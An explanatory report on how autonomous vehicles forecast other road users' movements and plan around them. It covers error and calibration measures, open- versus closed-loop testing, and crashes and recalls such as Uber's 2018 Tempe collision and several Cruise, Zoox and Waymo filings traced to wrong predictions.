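# Safe planning for autonomous vehicles when predictions of other road users are wrong

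## How an autonomous vehicle predicts other road users and plans around them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software steers, accelerates and brakes. The software has to choose a path several seconds ahead, and whether that path is safe depends on where everyone else will be when the vehicle gets there. Sensors can't measure future positions, so the vehicle also runs a program that forecasts how nearby people and vehicles will move, and it chooses its path partly based on those forecasts. Research on safe planning covers wrong forecasts and ways to build the vehicle so that they don't lead to collisions. Engineers call the vehicle whose planning is being discussed the *ego vehicle*. In this report, a *road user* is any pedestrian, cyclist, rider or driver other than the ego vehicle.

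### One pass from sensors to steering

The usual design divides driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this division to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the robot-car races that the American military's research agency began in 2004.

A pass starts with the sensors. The robotaxi company Waymo uses three kinds, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes. Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Detection software then picks out the objects in these readings, and tracking software matches each one to its detection a moment earlier. This produces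 a *track* for every road user, a short history of its position, speed and heading.

The predictor extends each track into a *trajectory prediction*, a forecast of the road user's positions over the next few seconds. The *planner* then chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle, and the controller turns that choice into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. The whole pass repeats several times a second with new sensor readings, so the vehicle carries out only the first fraction of each plan before replacing it. Most small forecasting errors therefore do no harm, because the next pass corrects them. Errors are dangerous when they are discovered too late for braking to prevent a collision.

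Some errors occur before prediction begins. A detector may label a bicycle as a motorcycle, or a tracker may swap the identities of two pedestrians who pass each other, so that the predictor receives a history that combines two people's movements. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues point out that most prediction benchmarks supply clean, curated tracks, so a model can be less accurate on a real vehicle.

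### What the predictor takes in and puts out

The simplest predictor assumes that a road user keeps its present speed and direction. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants of this constant-velocity model that hold acceleration or turn rate fixed instead. All of these models need little computation, but they ignore the road layout and other road users. According to *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), they are useful for predicting a vehicle's motion up to about one second ahead. Learned predictors typically forecast three to six seconds ahead.

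A learned predictor is a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic. It takes in the tracks of the road user and its neighbours, and usually a detailed map with the position of each lane and the state of its traffic light. The network estimates P(Y | X, I), the probability of the future positions Y of everyone in the scene, given the tracks X and the map and other surroundings I.

An autonomous vehicle has to estimate probabilities because the same past can lead to several futures. A car that approaches a junction at 8 m/s may turn right or go straight on, and for a while its track looks the same either way. A network that gave only one forecast would tend to average the two paths and predict one between them, where no driver would go. Modern predictors therefore output a few trajectories, each with a probability. For a pedestrian near the kerb, the output might be 80% for walking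 on along the pavement, 15% for stopping and 5% for stepping into the road.

Many predictors treat each road user separately, which can produce implausible combinations. Suppose two oncoming drivers reach a gap wide enough for one car, and each has a 50% chance of going first. If the planner multiplies the separate forecasts, it gets a 25% chance that both drive in at once, although in practice one nearly always gives way. *Joint* prediction forecasts the drivers together and can give a probability near zero that both enter. It also takes much more computation, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of road users.

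### How the planner uses the forecasts

A common type of planner generates many candidate paths for the ego vehicle, checks each one against the forecasts and keeps the path with the lowest total penalty. The penalty may include the risk of collision, lost time, harsh braking and breaches of traffic rules. Some planners use only the most likely forecast for each road user. Others weight the alternative forecasts by probability, so a small change in a probability can change the manoeuvre. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 30 to slowing down, and the vehicle would hit a pedestrian who steps out unless it slows. If the predictor gives a 2% probability of the pedestrian stepping out, holding speed has an expected penalty of 20, so the vehicle holds its speed. At 5%, the expected penalty is 50, so the vehicle slows.

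The ego vehicle also influences the road users whose behavior it predicts. A driver in the next lane may make room if the ego vehicle edges across, and close the gap if it does not. Some systems therefore make a separate forecast for each candidate path, an approach called ego-conditioned prediction. This allows more natural merging, but the plan may then be safe only if the other driver gives way, which they may not do.

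### Why seconds matter

Take an ego vehicle at 13.4 m/s, which is 30 mph. Suppose that 0.5 s passes between the moment a hazard becomes visible and the moment the brakes bite, and that the vehicle then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance to a standstill is

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4²/(2 × 7) ≈ 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 m,

and the stop takes about 2.4 s in all. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s covers 3.4 m in that time, roughly the width of a traffic lane. Somebody who is still on the pavement when the vehicle has to begin braking can be in the middle of its path before it stops.

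Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and this delays braking by another half second. The vehicle then travels 13.4 m before it starts to slow. If the pedestrian is 19.5 m ahead, only 6.1 m are left for braking, and the vehicle is still moving at about 9.7 m/s (22 mph) when it reaches them. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 60 mph the vehicle needs about 65 m to stop even without the extra delay.

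### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

The standard measures compare a forecast with what the road user actually did. *Average displacement error* is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over all time steps, and *final displacement error* is the distance at the last step. A three-step forecast that is off by 0.5 m, 1 m and 3 m has an average displacement error of 1.5 m and a final displacement error of 3 m.

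When a predictor puts out several trajectories, benchmarks usually score only the one that came closest, and report the error as minADE or minFDE. These scores can be good even when the most likely forecast is dangerously wrong. Suppose a predictor gives a 95% probability to a pedestrian staying on the pavement and 5% to them crossing. The pedestrian crosses, ending up 6 m from where the first forecast put them and 0.4 m from where the second did. The minFDE is an excellent 0.4 m, although a planner that relied on the most likely forecast would have driven straight at them. Brier-minFDE adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest trajectory, which raises the score here to 1.3. The *miss rate* is the share of road users for whom no forecast came close enough, which in the Argoverse benchmark means within 2 m of the true end point.

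Displacement also doesn't reflect the direction of an error. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues give the example of two errors of similar size. An error about a car that veers away from the ego vehicle hardly matters, but one about a car that crosses into its path may be fatal.

Safety therefore depends a good deal on whether the stated probabilities are accurate. A predictor can mark a region of the road and state a probability, such as 90%, that a pedestrian will be inside it two seconds from now. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the actual outcome falls inside the region, so 780 cases out of 1,000 is 78% coverage. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probability matches the observed share, so regions labeled 90% are well calibrated if they contain about 900 outcomes in 1,000. High coverage alone is easy to get, since a region the size of the whole street would have it.

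A predictor's regions can be too small or too large. If regions meant to contain 90% of outcomes contain only 78%, the predictor is overconfident, and the planner will route the ego vehicle through areas where people appear more often than predicted, which raises the risk of a collision. If the regions are far too large, the planner may find no free path. A 2 m wide vehicle in a 3.5 m wide lane has 1.5 m to spare, so a pedestrian's region that extends more than 1.5 m into the lane blocks the vehicle's path, even if the pedestrian never moves. The vehicle then stops or crawls, which disrupts traffic.

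Wang, Lavoie and colleagues write that current systems often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new or complicated ones. An average can hide both errors. Suppose a predictor's 90% regions contain the actual outcome in 95% of 900 familiar cases and 45% of 100 unfamiliar ones. That is 855 plus 45, or 900 out of 1,000, so the predictor passes a test for 90% calibration even though its regions miss more than half the time in unfamiliar scenes.

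*Out-of-distribution behaviour* is behaviour unlike that in the data from which the model learned. If nobody on a pavement in the training recordings moved faster than 3 m/s, a person on an electric scooter at 7 m/s is out of distribution. The change can also be less visible. In a city where drivers rarely stop at crossings, a pedestrian may approach the kerb exactly as people in the training data did, then wait where those people would have crossed. A check on the input alone would not detect this, because only the outcome differs.

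### Recorded data and closed-loop tests

Most of these measures come from *open-loop* tests. The tester feeds a model recorded traffic and compares its output with what happened next, but the output doesn't change the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the ego vehicle carries out its plan step by step, in simulation or on a road. Other road users can react to it, and its errors add up. Waymo compares replayed data to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic keeps moving regardless of what the vehicle does.

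Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven driving models that had been scored both ways. The open-loop score was a displacement error, here the distance between the model's planned path for the ego vehicle and the path a human driver had taken. The closed-loop score combined the share of a simulated route completed with penalties for collisions and other faults. UniAD had the smallest displacement error but the second-worst driving score. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With only seven models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites earlier work in which a simple network that received only the ego vehicle's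 speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on one popular dataset.

Some open-loop scores are better. The NAVSIM benchmark still replays recorded traffic, but it penalises a plan for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area, and rewards progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop performance across eight models. Some models still ranked differently on the two measures. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. They attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also report that the scoring rules behind those figures count slow driving separately, so the explanation is doubtful.

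Compounding error is a more general reason for the gap. *LaWanle* (2026) describes how a model that learned by copying human drivers makes mistakes that build on one another once it leaves the situations those drivers were in. A plan that drifts 20 cm towards the kerb puts the vehicle in a position that the recordings may not contain, and the next plan starts from there. An open-loop test resets the vehicle to the human driver's position before each plan, so these errors don't accumulate.

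Closed-loop simulation also has limits. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of computing it needs, the variation from run to run and the differences between simulated and real driving. A further limit is that the simulated pedestrians and drivers also follow models. If those models come from the same kind of data as the predictor, the test will contain little of the behaviour that the predictor gets wrong.

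### Driving models without a separate predictor

Some companies are moving away from the step-by-step design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of *end-to-end* systems, neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. In the purest version, the network produces no explicit list of road users or forecast of their movements. What it has learned about how people move is spread through its parameters, and a wrong forecast shows up only as a bad path. Because the network doesn't output its predictions, nobody can compute their coverage or widen them when a pedestrian does something odd.

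"End-to-end" often describes how engineers train a system, using errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part of it. A system trained this way can still have distinct parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one example, in which one network fuses the sensor readings, a second interprets unusual scenes, and both feed a decoder that forecasts other road users and generates paths for the vehicle. The whole model is trained end to end, but it still represents objects explicitly so they can be inspected, and a separate onboard layer checks each path before the vehicle drives it.

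Waymo argues that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Axios notes that Waymo's long experience does not settle the debate. But other developers also supplement their end-to-end models with other components. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's own diagram of its model includes a "safety expert sub-system", though few details of what it does are public. According to Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026), NVIDIA runs a conventional driving stack beside its end-to-end model, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time.

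A layer that checks a path for collisions needs its own assumption about where other road users will be over the next few seconds. That assumption can come from a learned forecast or from calculating everywhere they could reach within stated limits on speed and acceleration. An end-to-end driving model with such a layer still depends on the assumption being right.

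## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Crash investigations and recall filings are the main public evidence of wrong predictions on real roads. Few of them include the vehicle's predictions as well as its actions. The most detailed account describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018.

### The Tempe collision

The ego vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. At about 10 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recorded data, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated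 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents the data almost second by second.

Uber's system first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along the lane. The system combined this goal with the object's tracking history to generate possible paths.

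If an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's history and made a new prediction from its goal alone. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still use such a person's observed speed to forecast that they would cross, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman in Tempe as one.

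| Time before impact | Class | Forecast | Response of the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the ego vehicle's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left through lane | None |
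| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the ego vehicle's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the ego vehicle's path | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the ego vehicle's path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The Volvo was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking towards it from the left. She was already on the road, about ten feet from the kerb of the central reservation, when the system first detected her. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast was that she would stay out of the Volvo's lane, either standing still or moving up the lane beside it.

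The system tracked her position from the first detection until the crash, so it had the measurements for a better forecast. Even the constant-velocity model would have extended her path towards the Volvo's lane if it had used a few consecutive positions. But the system discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the crash, a class lasted long enough for a new history to begin, but the history covered only a fraction of a second, and the system predicted that she would follow the lane.

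The static forecast at 1.5 seconds also produced a bad plan. The system planned to steer right, which would have been reasonable for a stationary object on the left side of the lane. But the woman was walking to the right, closing the gap. The manoeuvre was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

### The braking rule and the supervisor

The wrong forecasts delayed the Volvo's response, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber's rule for emergency braking and the supervisor's inattention removed two other chances to prevent her death.

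The Volvo could have stopped without emergency braking if its system had correctly forecast, 3.9 seconds before impact, that the pedestrian would keep walking. The car was then 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. Within those limits, the car would have travelled about 26 m while the braking built up and another 16 m before stopping, leaving some 30 m to spare.

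By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. Uber's software treated this as an emergency and began *action suppression*, a one-second period in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The supervisor also had a chance to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the rule because false alarms might otherwise make the vehicle brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

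If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Volvo's own emergency braking system would probably have done much better, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. For the investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's speed and crossing angle. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided hitting her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed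 to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensor performance, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. They still suggest that braking hard, even late, could have saved her despite several seconds of wrong forecasts.

The last safeguard was the supervisor, whose phone was streaming a television show. In-car video showed her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It gave the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. NTSB covered the forecasting failure in a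 separate finding, that Uber had not adequately managed the risks from its system's known limitations.

Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put a second employee back in each car.

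### Avoiding a move that the other driver didn't make

Later cases come mostly from recalls. When a company recalls driving software, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. By then, the vehicles often have the corrected software. Companies write these reports themselves and have an interest in presenting a fault as rare, but they must describe the defect, and several have described it as a wrong prediction.

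*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, concerns a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. A driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the car's right rear side.

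The prediction failed because it assumed that a driver in a right-turn lane would turn right. Cruise argued that this assumption was reasonable, and the police found the Prius driver most at fault. But the Prius's speed was evidence against a turn. To take a corner with a 12 m radius at 40 mph, a car would need about 27 m/s² of sideways acceleration, roughly three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow to around 22 mph first. Cruise did not publish the Prius's distance from the corner, so the driver may still have had room to slow down.

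Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced its service area until it released new software on 6 July. It reported that the new version predicted such movements better and would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles, which had made more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns before the update, with one crash of this kind.

A robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox had a similar failure in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when a passenger car was edging out of a perpendicular driveway. According to Claims Journal (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue, so it slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car. The car's driver had stopped to give way, and the two vehicles collided. The robotaxi was empty and nobody was hurt.

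Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the error as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the robotaxi's lane. Zoox paused all driverless operations, and two days later its simulations indicated that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Zoox didn't explain the threshold, but stopping distance is a likely reason. With the delay and braking used in the earlier example, a vehicle needs about 32 m to stop from 40 mph, compared with 19.5 m from 30 mph. At lower speeds, a vehicle may have room to correct the same mistake. Zoox resumed service on slower roads, then installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

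Both vehicles crashed while trying to avoid a danger they had predicted. Cruise's car stopped because it predicted that the Prius would turn, but the Prius went straight and the stopped car was in its way. Zoox's robotaxi steered toward space that it predicted the other car would leave. A more pessimistic predictor might not have helped, since each forecast already included a conflict. Cruise's planner needed to allow for the Prius either turning or going straight, and Zoox's for the other car either pulling out or stopping.

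### Vehicles in two parts

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections and bends in the middle, pulled away from a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car's sensors initially detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. Although the rear section was in full view and slowing, the car began to brake too late and hit it at about 10 mph (Wessling, 2023, *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*).

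The two sections of a bus do move together, so the error was relying on an outdated estimate of the front section instead of a current measurement of the rear one. Nearly the reverse happened in Tempe, where the software discarded earlier positions that it needed. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January and corrected it across the fleet two days after the crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision from this cause. He attributed the crash to a rare combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and the moment the bus slowed.

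A towed vehicle also moves with the truck pulling it, but not always directly behind it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards through Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it trailed at a constant angle, off to one side. The tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo vehicle came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup.

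The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo vehicle was carrying riders, nobody was injured and the damage was minor.

Waymo (2024) attributed the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, but didn't publish the forecast. The software probably predicted that the pickup would go where its body was pointing or swing into line behind the truck, and either movement could have taken it out of the Waymo vehicle's lane. Both Waymo vehicles had the same software, so an error in one was likely to recur in any other that met the pickup, whereas two human drivers would not necessarily have made the same mistake. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the crashes and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January.

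### Braking hard for someone behind or alongside

Wrong prediction was one of several suspected causes of unnecessary braking in two further recalls. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covered its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. When a driver or cyclist approached quickly from behind, the software could brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. It might have wrongly predicted the follower's path, measured the follower's position poorly at close range, or reacted to an unrelated risk ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may have been connected. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion that a recall was needed, but filed one to close the investigation. The filing does not separate the eight collisions by cause, so it is unclear how many involved wrong predictions.

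Zoox's test vehicles had similar trouble in April 2024. In Las Vegas, one braked too hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcyclist who seemed to be trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind a test vehicle and crossed from its left to its right. Zoox reported that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back. NHTSA counted four collisions in its investigation, three of them with injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox finished updating its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless vehicles in November, and filed the recall in March 2025.

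These collisions show that braking can endanger a road user following closely, so a planner that brakes whenever a forecast is uncertain also has to consider who is behind.

### Recalls with other causes

Many well-known recalls of robotaxi software did not result from wrong forecasts. For example, correctly forecasting other road users' movements would not have prevented the behaviour behind two Waymo recalls. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) records that Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024 because they could fail to avoid a pole or similar object. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns vehicles that detected a flooded lane on a faster road and slowed, but might not stop.

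To avoid closed freeway lanes, a vehicle mostly needs to recognise the closure and give it enough weight. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in the spring of 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to its vehicles sometimes failing to recognise the construction zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

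Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes that November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that there had been 11 incidents without a collision. Waymo had no permanent fix yet and had stopped driving on freeways.

The other recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had obeyed an officer, and then something temporarily blocked its view of them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo described the fix as improving how its vehicles respond to manual commands. As in the Tempe and bus cases, the software had to decide what still held once its information was interrupted, but here it needed to retain an instruction rather than a forecast of somebody's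 movement.

Prediction was only part of the cause of Waymo's school-bus recall in December 2025. The vehicles would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drive on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps the vehicles from blocking buses and other priority traffic. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, the system sometimes determined that the vehicle was in a bus's way and should move.

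The new prediction method triggered the fault, but the underlying problem was a rule that let the vehicle move to clear the way when the law required it to stay stopped. Waymo's fix changed which of the two took priority. If staying stopped had come first, a wrong prediction about the bus would have done no harm. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo installed it.

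Some recalls by other companies involved faults even less related to prediction. Cruise's recall of November 2023 concerned what its software did after a crash, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Two Zoox recalls concerned perception faults. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a stationary robotaxi that could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes software that might not detect heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives a mix of reasons why vehicles crossed lane lines near junctions, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected changes of route.

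After a crash involving a pure end-to-end system, engineers might be unable to tell whether prediction or perception failed. A count of recalls attributed to prediction errors would therefore miss some of them, and it can't show how often predictions are wrong.

### Confident forecasts about unusual behaviour

Each wrong prediction came from a pattern that usually holds. Bicycles in a traffic lane mostly travel along it, drivers in a right-turn lane mostly turn right, and a towed vehicle normally follows in line. The software failed when it continued to act on these patterns in exceptional cases.

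The forecasts' confidence has to be partly inferred, because only Zoox used the word and none of the companies published the probabilities. But the vehicles acted as though one outcome was certain. In Tempe, the system repeatedly reclassified the woman within about four seconds. It could have treated those changes as a sign of uncertainty and slowed down, but it replaced one definite forecast with another.

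The objects involved were often ordinary. Software that looks for unfamiliar objects might have flagged a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, but probably not a bus leaving a stop or a car waiting at a driveway. With the bus and the car, the timing or the next movement was unusual, and the vehicle could detect that only once its forecast had begun to fail.

Cruise corrected the bus fault in two days, and Zoox corrected the driveway fault in nine. Such quick repairs are an advantage of a fleet with shared software, and Vogt expected continual software improvements to make voluntary recalls commonplace. But each repair came after a collision and dealt with a pattern that engineers could by then describe. The vehicle also needs a plan that remains safe when its forecast is wrong because of an exception no engineer has yet seen.

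## How often predictions are wrong or overconfident

### What operators publish

No robotaxi operator appears to publish how well calibrated its vehicles' predictor is. Companies release mileage, crash counts and recall filings, and Waymo releases recorded traffic for outside research. To check calibration, an outsider would also need the probabilities the predictor gave on the road and a record of what each road user then did.

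An operator could log both and report, for example, how often pedestrians stepped into the road after the predictor had put the chance at 2%. Out of 10,000 such pedestrians, about 200 should step out. If 500 did, the true chance would be 5%, which in the earlier example was enough to make the planner slow down instead of holding its speed.

Without such figures, the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from research models that forecast recorded traffic. A deployed predictor may do better, because it is trained on far more data, or worse, because it works from imperfect tracks.

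### Errors of current research models

Argoverse 2, a common benchmark, has 250,000 recorded scenes from six cities. A model is given five seconds of movement and forecasts the next six. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) compares the model it introduces with about a dozen others. For the best three, the closest of six forecasts ends on average about 1.2 m from the road user's true position, while the one the model rates most probable ends about 4 m away. In 13% to 14% of cases, none of the six ends within 2 m.

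Prediction errors are more common when road users turn sharply. Xu and colleagues separated about 25,000 validation cases by how far the road user turned over the six seconds. The MoCAR model missed by more than 2 m in 28% of cases with a turn of at least 45 degrees, and in 12% of the others. Two rival models, DONUT and QCNet, missed in 31% and 36% of the sharp turns. Sharp turns made up 12% of the cases but, on these figures, about a quarter of MoCAR's misses.

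A model can have a high miss rate without being overconfident if it gives its forecasts suitably low probabilities. Xu and colleagues note that they used MoCAR's probabilities only to rank its forecasts and did not test whether those probabilities were calibrated.

### Probabilities for alternative paths

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with the share that proved correct. If a group's forecasts have an average probability of 70% but are right 62% of the time, the gap is 8 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group.

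*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in the probabilities that models give to alternative paths. An established model called HiVT had an error of 0.04, or 4 percentage points, on the Argoverse 1 dataset. The paper's own version, which also estimates how much evidence supports each path, had an error of 0.00 after rounding on Argoverse 1 and 0.01 on Argoverse 2.

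These results show that a predictor can be well calibrated on average in scenes like those it learned from. But its probabilities only cover the paths it proposes, and they add up to 100% even when every path is wrong. On Argoverse 2, the version with an error of 0.01 had no path close enough to the truth in 29% of cases. A planner that considered only those paths would often be unprepared, however well calibrated their probabilities were.

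A low average calibration error can also hide a large error at particular probabilities. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predicted whether drivers in drone recordings of highways would change lane within four seconds. Their better model, a large set of decision trees, had an expected calibration error of 0.056. Yet when its predicted chance of a lane change was 20% to 40%, drivers changed lane considerably more often than predicted. Predictions in this range may well determine whether a planner leaves room for the other car.

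Kılınç and colleagues then corrected the probabilities using a separate set of recordings. The best correction replaced each predicted probability with how often predictions near that probability had come true. This cut the error to 0.022 without reducing the model's accuracy.

This correction may not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the test used a balanced sample in which lane changes were far more common than on a real highway. Suppose half the cases in the sample are lane changes, but on the road only one driver in 20 changes lanes within four seconds. A predicted 30% chance of a lane change that is accurate in the sample would then correspond to about 2% on the road. An operator would have to recalibrate the predictions for the traffic its vehicles meet.

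### Regions that miss pedestrians

Many pedestrian predictors give a most likely position for each future moment and an ellipse around it, assuming that errors follow a two-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution. If that assumption is right and the model is well calibrated, 39% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation's ellipse and 99% within the ellipse for three standard deviations.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) checked this for five models, using recordings of pedestrians from the ETH and UCY datasets, treated as four locations. Each model was given 3.2 s of movement and forecast the next 4.8 s. The table gives averages over the four locations, with coverage calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

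| Model | Average displacement error | Outcomes inside the 39% region | Outcomes inside the 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 1.06 m | 48% | 89% |
| Social-LSTM | 0.95 m | 54% | 89% |
| Social-STGCNN | 1.48 m | 42% | 88% |
| DSTIGCN | 0.56 m | 37% | 77% |
| Social-LSTM with a distance penalty | 1.27 m | 74% | 96% |

The first three models were underconfident near the centre of their forecasts and overconfident at the edge. This would happen if most pedestrians kept walking steadily, close to the forecast, while a few did something quite different. The edge matters more for safety. A planner that keeps the car out of the 99% region relies on only one pedestrian in 100 ending up outside that region, but with these models 11 or 12 did.

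DSTIGCN, the newest of the five predictors, had the smallest displacement error but the worst coverage at the 99% level. About 23% of pedestrians ended up outside its 99% region, and at the ETH location 38% did. Someone choosing by displacement error alone would have picked the most overconfident predictor.

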